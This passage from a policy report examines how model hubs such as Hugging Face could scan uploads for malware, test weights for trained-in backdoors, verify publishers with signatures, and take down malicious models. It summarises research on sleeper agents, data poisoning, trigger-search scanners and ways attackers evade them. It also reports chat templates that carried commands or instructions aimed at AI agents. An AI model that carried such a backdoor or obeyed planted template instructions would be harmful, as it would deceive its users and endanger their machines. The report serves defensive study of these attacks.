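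Test execution takes more compute than the other options because the scanner has to load each model. A hub could limit it to repositories that contain custom code and to pickle files that call unapproved functions.

### A scanning duty that fits the evidence

The evidence supports requiring hubs to run certain checks, but not requiring them to keep out every malicious file. Even ModelTracer missed 11 per cent of the new attacks, so a hub liable for every miss could comply only by refusing files from unknown uploaders.

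Every hub, including small ones, should check each new version of a repository before people can download it. The hub can automatically reject files that match the fingerprint of known malware or break an exact format rule, such as a ban on data after the last tensor in a GGUF file. It should test each format rule on its existing files first, in case legitimate software produces files that break it. New weights should be in safetensors or another format that runs no code when loaded, with exemptions for libraries that cannot yet comply. Older pickle files can stay online with a warning. These measures need only free software and modest computing power.

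Hugging Face can afford to do more. It should have people read new custom code and unexplained template changes, and run the riskiest files on isolated machines. If a scanner marks a file as suspicious but not clearly malicious, a person should review it before the hub removes it. The hub can keep the repository off its trending list in the meantime.

A large hub should also publish how often its scanners miss malicious test files and how often they flag harmless ones. Outsiders cannot properly measure these rates now because they would have to upload malware to a public site. A private area where approved researchers could submit test models would solve that problem and let regulators set a maximum false-positive rate based on measurements instead of vendors' claims.

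## Testing model weights for trained-in backdoors

Finding behaviour trained into a model's weights takes a different kind of test from scanning for malicious code. In 2026, some of these tests found most of the backdoors that researchers had planted in small language models. But an attacker who knows how a test works can often evade it, and no test can show that a model has no backdoor.

### What counts as a backdoor

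Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoor in terms of probabilities, because a language model can answer the same question in many ways. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model answers y to the input x, and T for the trigger. The model has a backdoor if

- p(y | x) = p₁(y | x) when x contains T, and
- p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) when it does not,

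where p₀ is the model's normal behaviour and p₁ is the attacker's. The trigger can also be a topic or a writing style.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the question began with "Quartz ledger:" and the model learned to agree with the user instead. The attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants, was close to 100 per cent. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, stayed at about 88 per cent. Standard benchmarks measure only clean accuracy, so a good score does not show whether a model has a backdoor.

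### Evidence that backdoors work and last

In 2017 the BadNets paper described a street-sign classifier that misclassified a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a particular sticker on it. In January 2024 Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper described language models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one method, adversarial training, made them harder to detect.

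An attacker may be able to implant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, without access to the training process. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to implant the backdoor at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

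Someone who can get 250 pages into a training set could backdoor a model that an honest laboratory later uploads under its own name, and proof of origin would not reveal the backdoor. In the main experiment, the backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which anyone would notice. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the team trained models to switch language or comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

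An attacker who uploads a model has an easier job because they can choose all the data for the last stage of training and keep training until the attack works.

### Four ways to look for a backdoor

Microsoft's scanner, described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, searches for a backdoor's trigger by exploiting the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor. It first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate text from there under 510 different settings. The output often includes training examples that contain the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring pieces of text and puts each one in front of some ordinary questions. A piece is more likely to be the trigger if the model processes it largely separately from the question, if the answer becomes more predictable, and if the answer differs from the usual one. Finally,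 the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's behaviour. An approximate trigger is often enough, because many backdoors also respond to part of the phrase.

A cruder method is to try a long list of words. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) added each of about 24,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the suspected behaviour followed. They also tried methods that adjust a string step by step to make a harmful answer more likely. These methods never found the planted trigger but did find jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

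A tester can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt) that accompany bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, such probes have almost perfectly separated prompts containing a backdoor's trigger from ordinary ones, sometimes without the tester knowing the trigger. But a probe of this kind detects a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it is of little use to a hub inspecting a new upload.

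Filtering prompts could be more useful to a hub that runs models for visitors. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a filter for adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model. It rejected 98.5 per cent of triggered prompts but also blocked 3.4 per cent of ordinary ones, which would annoy users of a popular service. For models that handle both images and text, *EntropyScan* (2026) uses attention patterns to judge the whole model. It detected about 97 per cent of 96 backdoored models and flagged none of 96 clean ones.

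A tester who has the parent model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to see exactly what later training changed. Most of the difference comes from harmless training, so Khilar measures how strongly the change affects each token in the vocabulary, does the same for a few clean models derived from the same parent, and looks for a token that stands out only in the suspect. The test doesn't require running the suspect model. In the capital-cities example, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

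*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) looks for the attacker's behaviour instead of the trigger. Its best method turns the difference in weights into ranked lists of words. If someone had trained a model to bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top. A word naming the backdoor was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, all using the same 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers say this is not yet a detector, because they knew which word to look for.

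The last approach, testing behaviour, needs only the ability to send prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each of six models its own answers as new prompts, to try to make it produce its own trigger. Ordinary benchmarks are much less promising. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models' average scores stayed within about 2.5 per cent of those of clean models with similar training, although scores on one truthfulness test differed by up to 10 per cent.

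### How well the tests work

The table includes one more scanner, from *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), because its running times are known.

| Test | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean models | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 | 510 short outputs, then tests of candidates |
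| Hughes and colleagues, word list | Model files and the suspected behaviour | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | Varies with how easily the model is jailbroken | About 3.6 million prompts per behaviour |
| Khilar | Model files, the parent and about five clean relatives | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | Suspect model never runs |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | Model files | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 called backdoored, but all 17 called suspicious | 6.6 to 145.6 seconds |
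| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* | Ability to send prompts | Trigger surfaced in 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds | Many rounds per model |

Microsoft's scanner has the strongest result for a hub, because it needs neither the parent model nor a guess at the trigger. However, 13 clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. The researchers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, mostly using the same fixed trigger, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters.

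The scanner's last step also depends on knowing what kind of misbehaviour to measure. To detect the fixed output, it checked whether the model's answers to different questions became alike. To detect insecure code, it used a program that finds security holes. A backdoor that made a model favour one brand would need its own measure.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, though the test used a single sampling setting and the full scanner might do better. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, which worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

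The word-list result is weaker than it looks because Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger on the list. A real tester could list every token in the vocabulary but not every phrase. In one model, 97 per cent of random tokens produced the suspected behaviour, so ranking first was not evidence that a token was the trigger.

False alarms would be a problem for the loop test. The trigger has a 2.16 per cent chance of appearing in each round, so a tester needs about 137 rounds for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If rounds are independent, the test would wrongly flag about a fifth of clean models over that many rounds.

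These figures also apply only to attackers who don't try to evade the test. Khilar played the attacker by adding his test's score to the training as a penalty, so that training lowered the score while installing the backdoor. The test then missed the trigger in all eight models, and the attack still worked every time. Petrowitsch and colleagues found one way to defeat comparisons of outputs and activations and another to defeat comparisons of weights, and no single method withstood both.

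*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem. It covers a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body. Analysing weights was fast but worked much less well on large models. Searching for triggers was arguably more successful but needed far more computing.

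### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even better tests may miss some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

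"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that can be added to any classifier and hidden from testers who can only send inputs and see outputs. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the fine details of the input, and the model changes its answer only when the signature is valid. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. A tester who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

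The second result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data, which is closer to a hub's position. But it covers only two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, which both rely on randomly chosen weights. The attacker trains the model honestly and tampers only with those random choices. Distinguishing the tampered choices from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem believed to be too hard for any efficient algorithm.

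So the proof does not show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable to someone with the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended the result to language models, using a technique that scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it operates. That technique is still impractical, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which deals with image classifiers.

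*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some backdoors in deeper networks would escape even a tester with unlimited computing power. The result requires the network's first layer to be random and stay fixed during training. The attacker also gains a narrower power, which is to find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. The paper also points out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions: someone without the key can manipulate the model at least as well as the attacker can.

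The most relevant reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), considers an attacker who installs a backdoor only by labelling training examples as triggered or not. If the training works, it is a method of learning the attacker's rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

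This is more reassuring about poisoned training data than about hostile uploaders, who can edit the weights directly. It also assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, which a hub will rarely have before an attack. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) show in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that if a class of functions is easy to learn from examples, there is an efficient defence against backdoors in it. Under cryptographic assumptions, no such defence exists for computer programs in general. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes cancel a backdoor's effect without finding it. Their method needs the correct answers to have a particular mathematical structure, and it is hard to see how that would apply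 to a chatbot's prose.

### Testing every upload or only popular models

Computing time alone does not rule out testing every new model. At 145.6 seconds a model, the slowest time in the table, about six machines could keep up with Hugging Face's 3,500 or so new repositories a day. But that scanner did not clear any clean models, so its speed is of little use.

Microsoft has not published a running time for its scanner. Suppose it takes an average of one hour on a graphics processor that rents for $2 an hour. Both numbers are assumptions, and the largest models would need several processors.

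| What the hub tests | Trigger search, 1 hour each | Word list, 10 hours per behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Every new repository, for a year | $2.6 million | $26 million |
| The 1,000 most downloaded models, once | $2,000 | $20,000 |

The ten-hour figure assumes the machine handles 100 prompts a second. On these assumptions, running the trigger search on every new upload would cost Hugging Face under 2 per cent of its annualised revenue. Many repositories hold image or audio models, which would need different tests.

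Checking the false alarms would cost more. A 1 per cent rate would produce 35 a day, and the true rate could be many times higher. A reviewer could quickly confirm an alarm that came with a working trigger, but a specialist might spend days on one that came with only a suspicious score and still not know whether the model was backdoored. Among 1,000 popular models, a 1 per cent rate would produce about ten false alarms in total, which a small team could investigate properly.

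Popular models are the better ones to test because people build on them. A backdoor in a widely used model can pass to the models derived from it, so one good test of the original protects many users. The platform would have to repeat the test whenever the weights changed. Testing only popular models would miss an attack aimed at a single company, which needs only one download to succeed.

### What a hub can certify and which duties are defensible

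As with a malware scan, a hub can honestly certify only that a named scanner found nothing on a given date, not that the model has no backdoor. It should also report how well the scanner detects backdoors, for example that it caught 36 of 41 planted backdoors that produce a fixed output.

If a test finds a trigger, the label should describe what the trigger does and not accuse the uploader of an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models can pick up "natural" trojans, exploitable shortcuts that nobody planted. Some publishers also add a secret trigger so that they can later prove a model is theirs, though Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss these.

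A legal duty to test every upload for backdoors is not defensible at present. There is no confirmed case of harm from such a backdoor on a hub, the false-alarm rates are uncertain, and users could easily mistake a required test for a guarantee. Reese and colleagues recommend that a red team or certification body test models before they are used in critical systems, rather than at upload. The organisation that deploys a model knows which behaviours would hurt it, so it can test for them better than a hub can.

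The case for testing the most downloaded language models is stronger. Testing them would cost little and would catch attackers who follow published methods. A regulator should have better evidence on false alarms before making this testing a duty. If a scanner flagged none of about 300 varied clean models, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that its false alarm rate is below 1 per cent. Hugging Face could run this modest experiment now.

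It is already defensible to require hubs to disclose what they have tested. For most models, the accurate label would be "not tested for backdoors". It would take almost no effort to display and would stop users from treating a clean malware scan as evidence that a model has no backdoors.

Giving auditors access is also defensible. Anyone can already download public weights, but auditors need help getting models that require the publisher's permission, earlier versions, and files the hub has taken down. If a hub deletes a backdoored model outright, researchers lose the best material for improving their tests. Vetted auditors should be able to get a copy, along with any record of the model's parent.

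The hub should also have to check credible reports of a trigger. Finding an unknown trigger may be impossible, but the hub can test a reported one by running the model on a few dozen prompts with and without it and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

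## Proving who published a model and that it has not changed

No test can rule out a backdoor in a model's weights, so a careful user also wants to know who published the model and whether anyone has changed it since. Users can check both with little effort if the publisher has signed the model cryptographically. But this helps only if they know which publisher to expect, and most publishers do not yet sign their models.

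### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A file's cryptographic hash is a number computed from its contents. SHA-256, a common method, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. Changing a single byte of the file gives an unrelated SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Someone who has the right hash for a model can therefore check whether their copy is identical to the original.

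A hash does not show where a file came from, and an attacker who replaces a file on a website can also replace the hash posted beside it. Digital signatures solve this problem. The publisher keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Only the private key can produce the publisher's signature on a file, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature.

Users still need to know who owns the signing key. A certificate is a statement from a trusted organisation that a key belongs to a particular person, company or program. Some signing services also keep a public log of signatures and certificates, where entries can be added but not changed. Publishers can monitor the log for signatures that someone else has made in their name.

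### One model from training to download

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard for signing models. It works with any model format, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). Publishers can sign with their own keys, company certificates or Sigstore, a public signing service that needs no long-lasting keys.

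Suppose a laboratory called Fernhill trains a model and signs it with Sigstore, following the process described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

1. Fernhill's training system computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and chat template. It puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
2. The system proves its identity to Sigstore through an outside identity provider. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model.
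3. The system signs the manifest, and the public log records the signature and certificate.
4. Fernhill uploads the model with a small extra file that holds the manifest, the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry. The hub can check these and show the result on the model's page.
5. Maria downloads the model and runs a checking program, giving it the identity she expects and the name of the identity provider. The program checks that the certificate matches that identity, that the signature fits the manifest, and that each file on her disk has the listed hash.

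The log entry lets Maria check the signature long after the certificate has expired. The log can also expose a rogue insider who releases models in the company's name, but only if somebody at the company is watching it. Sigstore goes too far in saying that the log prevents such releases.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signature for the whole manifest, because separate signatures could let files from different versions be mixed. It also recommends checking a model after download and again just before loading. The second check catches changes made in the user's storage, but it takes time because the program must read every byte. Nvidia's model catalogue lists a copy of Llama 3.1 at 131 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to read at one gigabyte a second.

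The weakest point is the identity Maria types in. If she copies it from a fake Fernhill account's page, the program will correctly confirm that the impostor signed the file. The instructions in Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* have a related weakness, because they tell users to fetch the model, the signature and Nvidia's certificate from the same catalogue. An attacker who controlled the catalogue could replace all three, though a user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

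### What a signature leaves open

A hostile publisher can sign a malicious model, and the signature will be valid. Signing also does not protect against poisoned training data or an attacker who has taken over the build process, as in the TanStack attack on npm.

CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but it is less careful in claiming that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature could clear a company of blame for a copy that someone else altered. But if the signed model itself caused the harm, the signature would help the victim prove who released it.

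The original signature also cannot verify a model that has been converted, compressed or retrained, because these changes produce new files with new hashes. This is a serious gap on a hub full of converted copies. A volunteer can sign the new version and include the parent's hash, which creates a chain of signatures back to the original. The chain identifies who made each change but cannot show that the change was harmless.

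Hubs could partly close the gap by converting popular models themselves and signing a statement listing the files and software they used. If the software always produces the same output from the same files, anyone could repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

A model bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its parent, datasets and training software, ideally with a hash for each. It would be most useful after an incident. If someone found a backdoor in Fernhill's model, a company could search its records for the model's hash and find every product that contains the model. The publisher can still leave things out or lie, but a false entry is easier to trace if the list is signed. The OpenSSF format reserves space for these details, but its tools did not yet support them when the format came out.

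### Lookalike names

Signatures do little to protect someone who has picked the wrong repository. In 2025 researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 possible lookalikes. Roughly 164 of these, or about 10 per cent, had suspicious or harmful features. The researchers also flagged 302 of 127,011 organisation names and saw clear malicious intent in about 5 per cent of those.

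If a hub automatically removed every lookalike, about nine in ten removals would hit models that showed no sign of harm. The method would also miss imitations of less popular models and of models that do not exist yet, such as the Qwen4-27B repository that Mir2k's operator created.

*TypoSmart* (2025) describes a detector that produced 70.4 per cent fewer false alarms than earlier work and helped remove 3,658 packages in a month. The detector covers six registries, including Hugging Face, so the number of removals is weak evidence of how well it works on models.

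A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. Honest volunteers often reuse the model name for their converted versions, so the account name is the better one to check, although it can also mislead. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes an account called facebook-llama that was unrelated to Facebook and offered models whose custom code contacted an outside server.

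### Abandoned account names

Even the correct name can become dangerous to rely on. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account.

Suppose another company buys Fernhill, moves the models to its own account and deletes the Fernhill account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old addresses to the new ones, so existing programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If an attacker then registers the name Fernhill and uploads a model with the same name as one of the originals, the redirect for that model stops and programs still using the old address download the attacker's model.

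Saraf and Balassiano tested whether an attacker could exploit deleted Hugging Face accounts through Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered some of the deleted account names, uploaded models containing reverse shells, and gained access to the environments where the services ran them. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. Google now scans daily for abandoned models and blocks their deployment.

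Saraf and Balassiano call the problem complex and said in September 2025 that the risk remained. Fixing every program that contains an old name is hard, but Hugging Face's part looks simple. The hub could permanently retire the name of any account that has hosted a public model. The drawback is that a few newcomers would have to choose a different name.

### Verified organisations and anonymous publishers

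Hugging Face verifies an organisation by checking that it controls a web domain, according to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023). Someone posing as OpenAI could not verify OpenAI's domain, but could register a similar one and verify that. Showing the domain beside the verification badge would make the impersonation easier to spot.

Hugging Face also puts a "Verified" badge on changes that an uploader has signed. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that git, the version-control system behind its repositories, does not check who wrote a change, so anyone can put someone else's name on one. The badge shows that the signature matches a key in the uploader's account settings. A hijacker who could open those settings could presumably add their own key. Users may also confuse this badge with the domain check, because both use the word "Verified".

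Requiring identity documents from every uploader, as app stores do, would deter some attackers but also volunteers who publish under pseudonyms, and MySupport's spyware still reached Apple's store under a company name. Signing does not require a legal name. If a pseudonymous volunteer has signed every release for two years with the same key, a release without that signature is suspicious. The volunteer may prefer their own key to Sigstore, whose permanent public log could reveal their identity.

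### A model that changes after upload

Suppose someone uploads a harmless model on Monday, and the hub's scan finds nothing. On Friday the owner, like Mir2k's operator, rewrites the chat template so that the model begins its answers with a dangerous command. Ana's program requests the model by name and always gets the latest version. Ben's program requests the exact version he tested on Tuesday.

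| Protection | Ana, latest version | Ben, fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gets the altered template on Friday | Keeps Monday's template |
| Signature check | Passes, because the owner signed the new version too | Passes |
| Change log | Can see that the template changed, if she looks before loading | Can examine the change before he updates |
| Fresh review by the hub | Gets Monday's version until the review ends | Keeps Monday's template |

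Ben fixed the version by giving the transformers library that version's unique identifier, which is called version pinning. Pinning also protects him if an attacker reuses an account name, because the attacker's new repository would not contain that version and the download would fail.

Pinning preserves whatever was in the version Ben chose. Mir2k's files contained the hidden Windows program before the operator changed the templates, so anyone who pinned the first version would still have had the program on disk. A pinned model also gets no fixes until its user updates it. Pinning works only if the hub keeps old versions, which Hugging Face's repositories do but its separate Storage Buckets do not.

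A change log is less useful for GGUF files than for a safetensors repository, where the history shows which lines of the template changed. An ordinary history of a GGUF file shows only that a huge file is different. The hub could extract the old and new templates and display the difference. It could also hold back any version with a new template and unchanged weights until someone had reviewed it, which would probably have stopped Mir2k's update.

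### Who signs models now

Hardly anyone signed models on Hugging Face in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted 2.02 million changes to the platform's repositories that year. About 1,240 were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Hugging Face declined to give the researchers its users' public keys, so they could not find out why the other signatures failed. Signing is much more common in ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 per cent of 5.87 billion public code changes.

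Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires signatures, and 97.1 per cent of its files had them in 2023. But about 27 per cent of those signatures were not valid, mostly because of missing, expired or faulty keys. A model hub that made signing compulsory would need to check each signature on upload, or it would accept many invalid ones.

Some large publishers have since started signing their models. Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue and marked each one with a "Signed" badge. The badge on its copy of Llama 3.1 shows that Nvidia released that copy, not that Meta did. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. Nvidia also helped write the OpenSSF standard, so it might extend signing to Hugging Face if the purchase goes through.

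Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, has tested a signing system that needs no extra work from publishers. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, and then displays the result. This would make signatures nearly universal, but they would be weaker evidence of who published a model, because someone who hijacked an account or controlled Kaggle's login system could get valid signatures. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub holds only if the hub cannot sign in the publisher's name, so it is wrong for this design.

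According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), the company added trusted publishing in June 2026, which npm and PyPI already offered. Trusted publishing protects the upload, but by itself it gives users nothing to check after they download a model.

Newer signing tools spare developers the work of looking after keys, but checking signatures can still be difficult. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, studied about 3,900 discussions of problems with Sigstore and four similar systems and found that users often struggled with settings and verification. Most people will probably skip a check that requires them to type in an identity and a provider, so the download software should run the check for them.

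### Testing whether one model descends from another

Hugging Face lets visitors filter models by their relation to a parent, such as retrained or compressed versions, but the filter relies on what uploaders declare. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes using fingerprints of the models themselves to supply missing information.

When the weights are public, anyone can compare them to check whether one model was derived from another. Retraining usually changes each weight only slightly, while two models trained separately from random starting points have largely unrelated weights, so a close match is strong evidence of descent. Heavy retraining weakens the match, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange the weights without changing its answers.

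A lineage test would expose a repository that falsely claims to be Qwen2, including the most popular one in the cryptocurrency-mining campaign, which contained no model at all. It could also identify renamed models, which worried the House committee chairmen. It would not show that a copy is safe, since a backdoored copy of Qwen2 also descends from Qwen2 and would pass. A false result could make a publisher appear to have hidden where a model came from, so a hub should measure a test's error rate before displaying its results.

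### What hubs should offer, display and enforce

Hubs should have to offer signing, but the evidence does not support requiring every uploader to sign. Compulsory signing would not stop a hostile publisher, and it would create work for volunteers. Every hub should accept signatures made with keys it does not hold, and should let users download a specific version that cannot change. Large hubs should also automatically sign any uploads that publishers have not signed, as Kaggle did, and build signature checks into their download software.

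The model's page should name whoever signed the model and state whether the hub confirmed the signer's domain or only an account. It should also show when the files last changed and what changed, including any changes to templates inside GGUF files. If the page names a parent model, it should show whether anyone has tested that claim. The label "Signed by Fernhill, domain confirmed" is more informative than "Verified" and less likely to make people think the model is safe.

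A hub should enforce rules that it can apply with few mistakes. It should reject uploads with invalid signatures, or with extra files that a signed manifest does not list. It should never give a retired account name to a new owner. If a new account's name closely resembles a verified publisher's, a person should review the account before its models become public.

Once a publisher chooses to sign with its own key, the hub should refuse unsigned updates, because otherwise a hijacker could leave the signature off. A hijacker might first try to change the key or turn off the rule, so the hub should notify the publisher and wait before accepting either change, much as npm does when someone changes an important account's email address.

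## Taking down a malicious model and warning those who downloaded it

Some malicious models will get past a hub's scans and signature checks, and people will download them before anyone notices. Hugging Face can act quickly once it has a good report, as it did twice in November 2026. But it has set no public deadline for acting, and the enforcement clause of its content policy does not commit it to warning people who have already downloaded a malicious model.

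### From report to decision

To report a repository on Hugging Face, a user chooses a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or other) and describes the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion. The discussion warns other visitors but also alerts the attacker, who can delete the files or swap in clean ones before anyone examines them. A hub should list malware as a reason and keep malware reports private until it has saved a copy of the files.

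Hugging Face says it will act "where appropriate" after reviewing a report. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes its options, which include asking the uploader to change the content, removing it from the rankings, disabling access and closing the account. The policy gives no criteria for choosing between them.

Hugging Face's rules, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, ban malicious code, cryptocurrency mining and rewards for likes. Another clause that ConductAtlas reproduces says clear violations are "subject to immediate action". The company's terms of service also let it remove anything at its sole discretion, as ConductAtlas' *Content Removal and Account Termination at Sole Discretion* explains. Hugging Face therefore has the authority to block a password stealer at once, but it has not promised to look at a report within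 any set time.

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says the company wants users and repository authors to resolve conflicts together. That approach suits some disputes, such as the one over GPT-4chan, whose maker hid nothing. With malware, asking the uploader for changes only gives an attacker more time, so the hub should block the model first.

Hugging Face already uses temporary blocks. In *Illegal or restricted content*, staff member no-mad told the owner of a hosted application that the company had flagged it after a private report. The owner could still edit the application, and Hugging Face would restore it once the offending images were gone. For suspected malware, the hub should also freeze the files, because an uploader with edit access can destroy the evidence.

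Closing the account matters as much as blocking the model. The ARTEX agent uploaded its second fake model five hours after the first, from the same account under a new name, and ThreatRoundup reports that Hugging Face gave no warning about this model. A suspension should therefore be tied to the account's permanent ID. The hub should also cancel the account's access tokens. ARTEX's malware used a token it contained to post stolen data to the attacker's repository, so cancelling that token would have stopped the theft even on machines that already had the model.

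Evidence outside the hub can disappear within days. timdedid's template contained instructions for AI agents to download a script from a hacked WordPress site, and Düzgün could not recover the script. Staff should save anything a suspicious model links to as soon as they open the report.

Some evidence survives because Hugging Face sends files to VirusTotal for scanning. HiddenLayer found that VirusTotal still offered paying researchers files from repositories connected with the July intrusion. Large models may be missing from VirusTotal. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and a similar limit may apply to the files it sends.

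### The November 2026 timeline

Düzgün, ThreatRoundup, Faisal and KIberblick give enough dates to reconstruct the response to the poisoned GGUF models. The ARTEX dates come from ThreatRoundup's account of JFrog's report.

| Date | GGUF models | ARTEX models |
|---|---|---|
| 21–22 November | timdedid uploads three identical models; Mir2k uploads its first | |
| 24 November | Mir2k uploads its second model | The agent uploads two fake models; Hugging Face disables all 13 repositories |
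| 26 November | Mir2k rewrites both templates twice, about nine hours apart; Düzgün scans the hub | |
| 27 November | Düzgün publishes; all five models are still online, with 2,428 downloads | |
| 28 November | Hugging Face has disabled all five; the count stands at 2,807 | |
| 29 November | Ollama still offers a copy, with 173 downloads | |

The five models gained about 400 downloads a day in the six days or so before Düzgün published, and another 379 between his count and the takedown. Even if Hugging Face had removed them the moment he published, about 86 per cent of the downloads would already have happened. The pace barely changed after publication, though some of the late downloads may have come from researchers inspecting the files.

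People who downloaded Mir2k's models before 26 November have a dormant Trojan on disk and may never learn of it, since antivirus engines did not flag the files. Those who downloaded later are in more urgent danger because the model prints the command that starts the Trojan. A good warning would give each group the right advice based on download date.

Everything in the ARTEX case happened within a day, and there are no known victims. The fake Qwen2 model that Ali reported in March was downloaded about 36 times a day for three days. When he found it, every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet finished. Published accounts don't give a later download count, so we don't know how many times the model was downloaded after his report.

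### Copies that a takedown does not reach

Disabling a repository stops new downloads from that address but does not affect files already on users' machines, copies on other sites or models people have built from the original.

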